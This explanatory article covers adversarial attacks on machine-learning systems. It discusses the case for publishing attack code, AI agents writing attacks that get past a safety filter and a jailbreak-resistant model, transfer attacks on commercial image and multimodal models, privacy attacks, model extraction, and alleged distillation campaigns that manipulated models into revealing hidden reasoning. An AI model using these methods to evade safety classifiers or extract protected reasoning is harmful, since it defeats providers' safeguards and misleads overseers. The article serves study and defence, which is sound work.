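The case for publishing attack code rests mostly on the history of failed defences. Researchers have often published defences against adversarial examples that worked in their own tests, but that others later broke. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that failed under later analysis. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several at once in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. Carlini and Tramèr have built much of their careers on such attacks, so they have an interest in the work being seen as valuable. But their claims are easy to check, because anyone can run a defence on the pictures they altered and count the mistakes.

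Many of these defences failed because they hid the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose the owner of the two-input filter makes it report only "blocked" or "allowed" instead of a score. A tiny change to the input now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The input (0.8, 1.2) still gets through, but the owner might conclude that the filter is safe. An attacker with the filter's code could calculate the gradient from the score that the filter converts to a word. The 2018 paper called this problem "obfuscated gradients" and warned that it gives "a false sense of security". An owner who has only weak attacks to test with is unlikely to discover the problem.

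Defenders also use attack code to build defences. Adversarial training requires a working attack, which developers use to generate adversarial examples during training so that the model learns to label them correctly.

Comiter's report contains the main argument against publication. With an ordinary software flaw, the weakness is usually unknown and the remedy is fairly easy to make, so disclosure leads to a patch. He gives the example of EternalBlue, a flaw that the US National Security Agency kept secret and that later played a part in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Critics blamed the agency for not reporting it in time for others to fix it. With attacks on AI, Comiter writes, "the vulnerability is known but the remedy is unknown". He made this point about publishing protections, but it also applies to attack code, because attackers can use published code at once while the owner of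 the filter has no patch to install.

Musser and colleagues largely agree about the lack of patches. Fixing a model may require expensive retraining, the new model may do worse on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no fix is feasible. They therefore expect owners to be more likely to leave systems with known weaknesses online. They still recommend public funding for open-source tools that help people develop AI more securely. Owners can respond to a weakness they can't remove, for example by having people review doubtful cases or by relying less on the model, but first they need to know how serious it is.

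The lack of a remedy also weakens the case for secrecy. Comiter points out that if a weakness is permanent and an adversary can already exploit it, one country's restraint won't stop that adversary. He sees more danger in spreading an attack so sophisticated that others couldn't have developed it alone. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that researchers shouldn't assume the same of publishing AI research. The effect depends largely on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it to protect systems.

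On this reasoning, withholding another version of the gradient-sign attack would achieve almost nothing, since the method has been public since 2014 and defenders need it for testing. Delaying publication makes more sense for a new attack on a system already in use, if outsiders would struggle to reinvent it and the owner needs time to respond. Language models may be weakening this case for delay by making attacks easier to reinvent.

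### Attacks written by language models

Until recently, automated attacks worked much better on image classifiers than on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how simple algorithms that needed little compute came to break image defences more reliably than any person could by hand. The algorithms for attacking language models were slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune, and experts routinely did better through trial and error. A toolkit could therefore replace less of an attacker's skill when the target was a language model.

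Carlini and colleagues designed *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could do the work of an expert who attacks image defences. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 from a Google self-study course, whose authors rewrote published defences to be easy to analyse. For each defence, an AI agent gets the code and 1,000 images and has to write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original level.

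The researchers split the task into four steps: get the defence running in a standard form, make its gradient usable, try a single gradient-sign step, and extend this to many steps. In their first round of tests, the best model on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most of the failures came before the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A toolkit already contains the code for the last two steps, but its user still has to connect it to an unfamiliar defence, which the agents struggled with most.

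The agents' scores rose within months. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported these results:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns suggests that tidy exercises are a poor way to judge attackers' tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of real defences. All these models are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

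The attempts were also cheap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence attempted, or about $4 for each real defence it broke, and the most expensive model cost $3.74 per defence attempted. An expert's time would cost far more. But the agents had the complete code of each defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial filter usually lacks. Research code is also much smaller than the software a company runs, though often messier.

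*Claudini* (2026) went further and asked agents to invent attack methods rather than apply known ones. The researchers gave an agent 33 published methods for attacking language models, the results of each, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a method, wrote the code, checked its score and tried again, for about 100 rounds. One target was an open-weight OpenAI filter that labels messages safe or unsafe. Of 40 harmful requests the agent hadn't seen, the best published method got 47.5% past the filter and the agent's best got 80% past. Another method, which agents developed on three unrelated models, succeeded in every test against a Meta model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%.

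These were white-box attacks, and the agents used a GPU cluster. Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting published methods, and new ideas were rare. An attacker with such an agent would need less skill but more computing power than someone who runs a toolkit.

*Claudini* also tested how much the published code helped the agents. Some runs began with all 33 methods and others with only one, though the agents could still use the internet. The researchers measured how far each attack was from forcing a model to produce a chosen text, where zero meant complete success. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with the single method, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had found that giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack on a defence made little difference. The later agents may have been better at using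 such material, and they also had working code and measured results instead of a paper.

Withholding code can therefore still slow an attacker who uses AI, at least for unpublished methods, but it does much less for methods already described in public. When Opus 4.6 started with a single method, it found another published attack online and downloaded a second, smaller model that the attack needed to speed up its search.

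## Public models and data as practice targets

An attacker who can't download a company's filter can practise on a surrogate model and then send the finished picture to the company, which may see only this final attempt. The attack works if it transfers, meaning that an attack prepared on one model also succeeds against another.

### How much the attacker has to know

Comiter ranked attackers by their access to the target, starting with the easiest case. An attacker who has the model itself can use standard methods directly. Many models are public, and others sit on poorly protected computers because their owners don't treat the files as sensitive. An attacker who has only the training data can train a "copy model" on it and attack that, or collect similar data if the original is private. An attacker with neither the model nor the data can learn from the answers of a public API. In the hardest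 case, the attacker has none of these, and Comiter suggested uploading altered pictures to a website until it leaves one up.

Even in that last case, the attacker can learn something about the filter when it removes a picture. Comiter's order also leaves out an easy option, which is to download a finished model that does a similar job, such as Bumble's detector. This requires no data collection or queries, but it works only if the downloaded model and the target make similar mistakes.

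### Why attacks transfer

The two-input filter from the last section shows when they do. It scores a picture as 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 and blocks any picture that scores above zero, including (1, 1). An attacker who can't see those weights can instead take a gradient-sign step of 0.2 on a surrogate.

| Surrogate's weights | Altered picture | Target's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −0.8 | (0.8, 1.2) | −0.1 | Gets through |
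| 1.5 and 0.3 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.3 | Blocked |

The weights of the first surrogate are wrong but their signs are right, so its attack is identical to one prepared on the target. The second surrogate has the wrong sign for *b*. Lowering *b* raises the target's score and undoes half of the gain from lowering *a*. In general, for a step of size *ε*:

fall in target's score = *ε* × (total size of the target's weights where the signs agree − total size where they differ)

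With the second surrogate, the fall is 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2. The attacker could still succeed with a step larger than 0.5, but a step of about 0.167 is enough when both signs are right. An attacker with a poor surrogate therefore has to make a more visible change.

An attack on a photograph can succeed with a less accurate surrogate, because small effects on the score add up over many pixels. In the earlier example of a photograph with 150,528 inputs, moving every value by one level lowered the score by about 5.9. If a surrogate gets 55% of the signs right and 45% wrong, a tenth of that effect remains. The score then falls by about 0.59, which is enough to get a picture with a score of 0.5 past the filter.

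*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls this agreement gradient alignment and treats it as one of three factors in whether an attack transfers. Another is the size of the target's gradient. A model whose answers change little when its inputs change is harder to fool with any surrogate. The third is how much the surrogate's loss, the measure of error the attacker tries to increase, varies at the altered input.

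### The first attacks on commercial services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built surrogates using only the labels a service returned. They uploaded 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for customers. MetaMind trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy that they could query but not download.

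The team then acted as outsiders, drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, having MetaMind label them, and training a surrogate on the labels. Next they changed each picture slightly in the direction given by the surrogate's gradient and had MetaMind label the results. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds.

MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 78.72% of the pictures altered with the trackpad surrogate. The rate was 84.24% for a surrogate that started from 150 digits in the dataset's test set. The trackpad surrogate was only 67% accurate, but the attack worked because its boundaries between digits were in roughly the same places as the target's.

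The team also attacked similar training services from Amazon and Google, using surrogates based on logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the two-input filter does. After 800 queries, the altered pictures fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and a better way of choosing them, the rate for Google rose to 97.72%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also reports attacks on these two services. It shows that attacks can transfer between models that use different learning techniques, so an attacker doesn't have to know which technique the target uses.

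These high rates came from an easy test. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of 255 levels, which is almost ten times the usual limit for colour photographs today. A black-and-white digit stays readable after such a change, but a photograph would look damaged. The researchers had also supplied the targets' training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this experiment trained models on customers' data, while Google trained its ready-made Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data.

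In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked a ready-made service without sending it any queries while preparing the attack. They downloaded five public networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They tried untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the label the attacker chose.

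Untargeted pictures prepared on one network fooled a second network 61–95% of the time. Targeted pictures produced the chosen label on a second network at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues then prepared pictures on four networks at once, so the changes couldn't depend on a quirk of any one network, and tested them on the fifth. The targeted rate rose to 11–46%, and the untargeted rate to at least 94%.

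The service was Clarifai, and the team did not know its training data, model or list of labels. When the team prepared targeted pictures on four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to their real content, and 18% got labels close to the chosen one. With a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged the labels by eye, on 100 pictures per method. For someone attacking a nudity filter, the 76% figure matters more, because any harmless label will do.

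Liu and colleagues found that attacks transferred between the five networks even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. The photograph example suggests how attacks can transfer with so little alignment. If all the weights are the same size, a surrogate with 55% of the signs right has a gradient about 84 degrees from the target's, which is nearly perpendicular but still useful. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' boundaries around a picture lined up well, so a large enough move in one direction took the picture out of the correct region for all of them. Three of the networks had similar designs, from the ResNet family, but attacks did not reliably transfer better among them.

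Attacks transfer less well when the target model deals with a different subject from the surrogate. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tested this with four ImageNet networks as surrogates, changing each colour value by at most 10 levels. A classifier of bird species was only 29.15% accurate on the altered pictures, while a classifier of house numbers was still 85.85% accurate. A public model trained on everyday photographs may be of little use against a system that reads X-rays or bank cheques.

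### Attacks on models that describe pictures

Many commercial language models can now describe pictures, and targeted attacks on these models have improved quickly. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five public models as surrogates. Three were versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The attacker chooses a starting picture, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a train. A program then alters the starting picture over 300 small steps, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels, until all five surrogates represent it much as they represent the target. The program also varies the brightness and colour balance as it works, so that the result depends less on how any one model processes pictures.

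Jia and colleagues asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the chosen one, and had GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted 0.5 or more as a success. Over 1,000 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average against six commercial models. In August 2026 they tested five newer ones:

| Target | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
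|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three attacks used the same surrogates and the same limit. The GPT-5.6 models looked fairly resistant until someone tried a better method, so an older attack's low success rate is weak evidence that a model is safe.

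The rates also depend on the threshold for success and the choice of test. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a similar attack with a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and its success rates against six commercial models ranged from 3.3% to 12.1%. The attacks often change the general subject of the description but rarely make it match the chosen picture closely. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), the same attack on open models had a targeted success rate of 63.33% in one test and 29.54% in another.

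Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. But *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which used a single surrogate model, found that small models in the GPT-5 series resisted attack better than those in the GPT-4.1 series.

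Altered pictures can also fool models after an ordinary upload. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog when accessed through the browser pages that customers use. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. Getting a model to misdescribe a panda is also a different task from getting a forbidden picture past a filter, which may combine several models with human review.

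### Targets built on a public model

CLIP may only resemble the part of a commercial model that processes pictures. The attacker is in a stronger position if the owner built the target from a public model that the attacker can also download. Owners often do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data, and this may change its weights only slightly. If a company fine-tuned a public filter with weights of 1.8 and −0.9 into the two-input filter, with weights of 2 and −1, the signs would stay the same, so every gradient-sign attack on the public version would work on the private one.

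Some owners leave the public part unchanged and train only a new final stage. An attacker can then calculate exactly what the final stage will receive. If an altered picture produces the same internal numbers as a harmless one, the final stage gives both the same output, even if its weights are secret. The attacker can prepare such a picture without querying the owner's system, but has to know or guess which public model the owner used.

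Grosse and colleagues found in a survey that building on public models is common. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP to process text prompts.

The evidence that a shared origin raises success rates is indirect. Jia and colleagues used the smallest InternVL3 model as one of their surrogates and the much larger InternVL3-78B as one of their open targets. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time against InternVL3-78B, 82.3% against Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 88.5% against LLaVA-1.6-7B. The family connection didn't clearly raise the success rate, but models in one family don't necessarily share weights, and the three targets differ in other ways. The makers of the commercial models keep their designs secret, so the high success rates against those models could come from shared parts or only from similarity.

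### What the weights reveal about training data

Weights can also help an attacker learn about the people in the training data. Membership inference means working out whether a record was in the training set. Through an API, the attacker sees only the model's final answer, but an attacker with the weights can also see the activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates to reach that answer. According to Hintersdorf and colleagues, activations make membership inference easier.

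Model inversion usually relies on the weights even more. The attacker uses a second model to turn a list of numbers into a realistic face, then feeds the face to the target model. Using the target's gradients, the attacker adjusts the numbers to raise the target's confidence that the face belongs to a chosen class. After many adjustments, the face may resemble someone in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues warn that even a public model that only classifies hair or eye colour could reveal people's identities in this way.

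Bumble's detector has only two broad classes, so model inversion would probably produce a generic picture. Membership inference is more worrying because, in principle, someone who already had an intimate photograph could test whether it was in the training set. A positive result would suggest that somebody had sent the photograph through one of Bumble's apps.

Even after a person has a photograph taken off a website, a model trained on it may still contain traces of it, and the model's publisher can't recall copies of the weights. Keeping the weights private is only a partial remedy, because generative models sometimes repeat text or pictures from their training data, such as a real social security number, and can do so through an API too. Hintersdorf and colleagues compare open and closed models in general terms and don't measure how much an attacker gains from having the weights.

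They also point out that victims of unauthorised data use can use the same attacks themselves. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI for allegedly training Stable Diffusion on its pictures without a licence. Membership inference could help such a company show that its pictures were in the training set, and individuals could use it to check for their own photographs.

Such evidence would be stronger for a large archive than for one person. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of pictures that the developer never used. One flagged photograph proves little, but if the test flags 3,000 of a photo library's 10,000 pictures, error would account for only about 100 of them. The library would still have to establish the error rate, using similar pictures that it knows were not in the training data. A developer that keeps its weights private makes such testing harder for rights holders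 as well as for attackers.

### Defences and their costs

An owner who builds on a public model can fine-tune it in secret, so that attackers have only an outdated version. How well this works depends on how much the fine-tuning changes the gradients. In the two-input filter, it would have to reverse the sign of a weight, which would also reverse the effect of that feature of a picture and probably cause more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Secrecy alone is a weak defence, since Clarifai's model was secret, as were all the commercial models that Jia and colleagues attacked. An attacker who can query the fine-tuned model can also train a new surrogate on its labels, as Papernot and colleagues did. Secret fine-tuning requires at least another round of training and testing, and none of these experiments measured how well it protects against transfer.

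Defenders can also run several different models and block a picture if any of them flags it. Suppose an altered picture has a 75% chance of fooling each of three filters. If the filters' mistakes were independent, the picture would fool all three 42% of the time. But transfer means that their mistakes are related, and Liu and colleagues showed that attackers can prepare a picture on several models at once, so the real figure would be higher. Using three filters also roughly triples the computing for each picture and adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless pictures, the three together could block up to 6%.

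The evidence for adversarial training is better. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on altered pictures, then attacked it both directly and through a surrogate. The change sizes below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Success of direct attack | Success through surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
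| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training the target on inputs with large adversarial changes nearly stopped attacks that used changes of the same size. Training it on small changes mostly hid its gradient, as many failed defences have done. The surrogate still had a usable gradient, so attacks computed on it worked far better than attacks computed directly on the target.

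Google's service didn't let customers generate new adversarial examples at every training step, so the team also tried a cruder version of adversarial training there, adding a large batch of altered digits to the training data. The resulting classifier misread 8.75% of ordinary digits, compared with about 8% for the earlier one, and the transferred attack succeeded every time. Proper adversarial training avoids that failure but takes more computing, because the developer has to generate new altered pictures throughout training.

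Cleaning pictures before they reach the model takes fewer resources, and Jia and colleagues measured how much it helps. On a smaller sample of 100 pairs per model, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a defence. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, reduced this to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. The best method, a trained cleaning program called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%. Cleaning also removes detail that the model may need to process ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker who guesses which method the owner uses can add it to the practice runs and look for changes to the picture that still work after cleaning.

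## Copying a model through its online interface

Someone who can query a paid image filter may want to copy it as well as get past it. Copying a model by querying it is called model extraction, and it can recover either the model's parameters or only its behaviour.

In exact extraction, the attacker recovers the model's parameters, or other values that give identical results. This works for small models and for parts of large ones. An attacker can also imitate a model's behaviour by training a new model on the original model's answers. The new model may have a different design and different parameters.

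Imitating a language model is usually called distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies regularly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they can license others to do the same. Distillation without the provider's permission is a form of extraction. The training works the same way with or without permission, so the method alone is not enough to tell whether a case of distillation is legitimate.

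### Solving for the weights of a small filter

The two-input filter from earlier sections calculates the score 2*a* − *b* − 0.5. Suppose the service converts this score into a probability that the picture is forbidden, using the standard logistic formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An attacker can reverse the formula. The logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), known as the log-odds, equals the original score. Three queries then recover the whole filter:

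| Input (*a*, *b*) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The offset is −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | The weight of *a* is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | The weight of *b* is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 |

A filter of this kind with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one offset, so copying it takes *d* + 1 queries. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, that would be 150,529 queries.

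Rounding the probabilities barely helps the owner. If they are rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would calculate weights of 2.01 and −1.03 and an offset of −0.49. If they are rounded to one decimal place, the weights would be 1.79 and −0.98. These still have the correct signs, and a gradient-sign attack needs only the signs.

Returning only "blocked" or "allowed" helps more, because each answer reveals only whether the score is above zero. The attacker has to search for the points where the answer changes. When *b* is 0, the filter allows *a* = 0 and blocks *a* = 1, and the answer changes at *a* = 0.25. The attacker can locate this point to within about 0.001 in ten queries by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Another ten queries with *b* at 1 locate a change at *a* = 0.75. The line through these two points is the filter's boundary.

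The attacker has now used about 20 queries instead of three and has learned less. The copy blocks the right pictures, but the attacker can't tell from the labels whether the model uses 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 or 4*a* − 2*b* − 1, which has the same boundary but gives more extreme probabilities.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) demonstrated extraction on BigML and Amazon, two commercial services that hosted customers' models and charged for each query. For models with a logistic output, they solved equations like those above. For decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests, they developed a separate method that traces the paths through the tree. The attacks took advantage of the fact that the services returned confidence scores and accepted incomplete inputs.

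Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks that used only the labels a model returned, and found them less effective but still potentially harmful. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations. The models on such services were small by today's standards. A large neural network has many layers of parameters, which an attacker can't solve for as directly.

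### The last layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model is an exception. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has numbers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how this difference lets an outsider work out the length of the hidden state, also called the layer's width.

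In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, *x* and *y*, the last layer might give the tokens scores of *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*. The third score is then the sum of the first two, whatever the text. Because the model has only two numbers to vary, all its lists of three scores lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who never sees *x* or *y* can collect a few lists, find the plane and conclude that the hidden state has a width of two.

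For a real model, the calculation is

*z* = *Wh*

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* is the last layer's table of weights and *z* is the list of scores. *W* has one row per token and one column per number in *h*, so every *z* is a mixture of the same columns. If the width is 2,048, an attacker who collects 3,000 varied lists will find that only 2,048 are independent and that the rest are combinations of those. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, does the counting.

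The same technique recovers *W*, but only up to a change of coordinates. If a model doubled every number in the hidden state *h* and halved every weight in *W*, the scores would stay the same, so an attacker who sees only the scores couldn't tell the two versions apart. The attacker can remove some of this uncertainty because models usually rescale *h* before the last layer, which places it on a sphere, but still can't determine the rotation or reflection.

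In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this attack to recover the entire last layer of two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries, up to a change of coordinates. The models were ada, with a width of 1,024, and babbage, with a width of 2,048. The researchers also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more capable model, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

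The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, so nobody could run a copy of ada from the results. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards to make the attack harder. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* goes slightly further and describes how the scores can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one, though this is still far from a working model.

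### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2025 and 2026

To get a working language model, an attacker has to imitate the original by sending it a large number of tasks, saving the answers and training another model on them. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before its final answer, are especially useful for training because they can contain information that the answer leaves out. Providers therefore try to hide them.

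OpenAI began warning about such copying in early 2025. In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The letter described networks of unauthorised resellers and "third-party routers", which get around access restrictions by passing requests on.

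Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and doesn't sell access to them in China, published more detailed accusations eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to three Chinese firms. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven firms and reported much larger numbers.

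| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
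| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

Anthropic had also told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

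Anthropic said it had identified the firms from internet addresses, technical details attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the firm's published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the accusations more credible, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

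Most of the alleged access went through resellers known as "transfer stations". They open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to customers the provider would refuse. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Anthropic said that SenseTime bought such conversations, and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company.

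The September report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model, or a DeepSeek model got Claude's answers instead. According to Anthropic, the firms kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some requests contained passwords and surveillance records, which the customers unknowingly exposed to an American company.

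OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, makes a similar accusation. OpenAI sends its models' hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and customers return it with their next request. The campaign's operators manipulated the models into writing out this reasoning, without breaking the encryption. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later linked more than 15,000 users to related activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

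OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't know whether a single group was behind all of it. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. There is better evidence for the weakness itself. Independent researchers tested it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported it to the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. After the companies responded, the researchers could no longer reproduce the same attacks.

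Google's Threat Intelligence Group has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Three American agencies supported the companies' accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, including StepFun, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Its dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

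### Replies, and doubts about the gains

Moonshot denied in July 2026 that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment on Anthropic's February accusations when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese developers.

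Critics also point out that the American AI companies making these accusations face similar ones from authors and publishers, who say the companies trained on their work without permission. This weakens the companies' claim that learning from somebody else's output is theft, but it doesn't make the fraudulent accounts legitimate.

How much the accused firms benefited is much less clear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because only some of them produced new training material. Anthropic said that Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, that Moonshot served Claude's answers to customers, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

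Anthropic says it found large gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no measurements. A student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic also reports that the student can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. Some experts doubt that distillation alone explains the speed of Chinese progress, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*.

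An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much hidden reasoning helps someone copy a model. The company trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student got the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other got only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first student usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only with the most computing power tested, and with less, the other student did better.

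OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning could still limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. But the advantage looks fairly small, and both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure how much distillation improves on training without it.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Providers can make a model harder to copy by returning less information. An image filter's provider can return labels without probabilities, which raises the number of queries an attacker needs. But honest customers also use the probabilities, for example to send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer. A language model's provider can hide or summarise the model's reasoning, but customers are then less able to check how it reached an answer.

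Stronger protection of a model's reasoning can work well in the provider's own tests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Attackers outside the company may find methods that the test didn't include.

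Some of these protections also restrict honest developers. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a conversation. Copiers use such changes to draw out the reasoning, but honest developers might also make them to shorten a long conversation or correct an instruction. The NSA and its partner agencies advise companies to go further and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected copiers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why.

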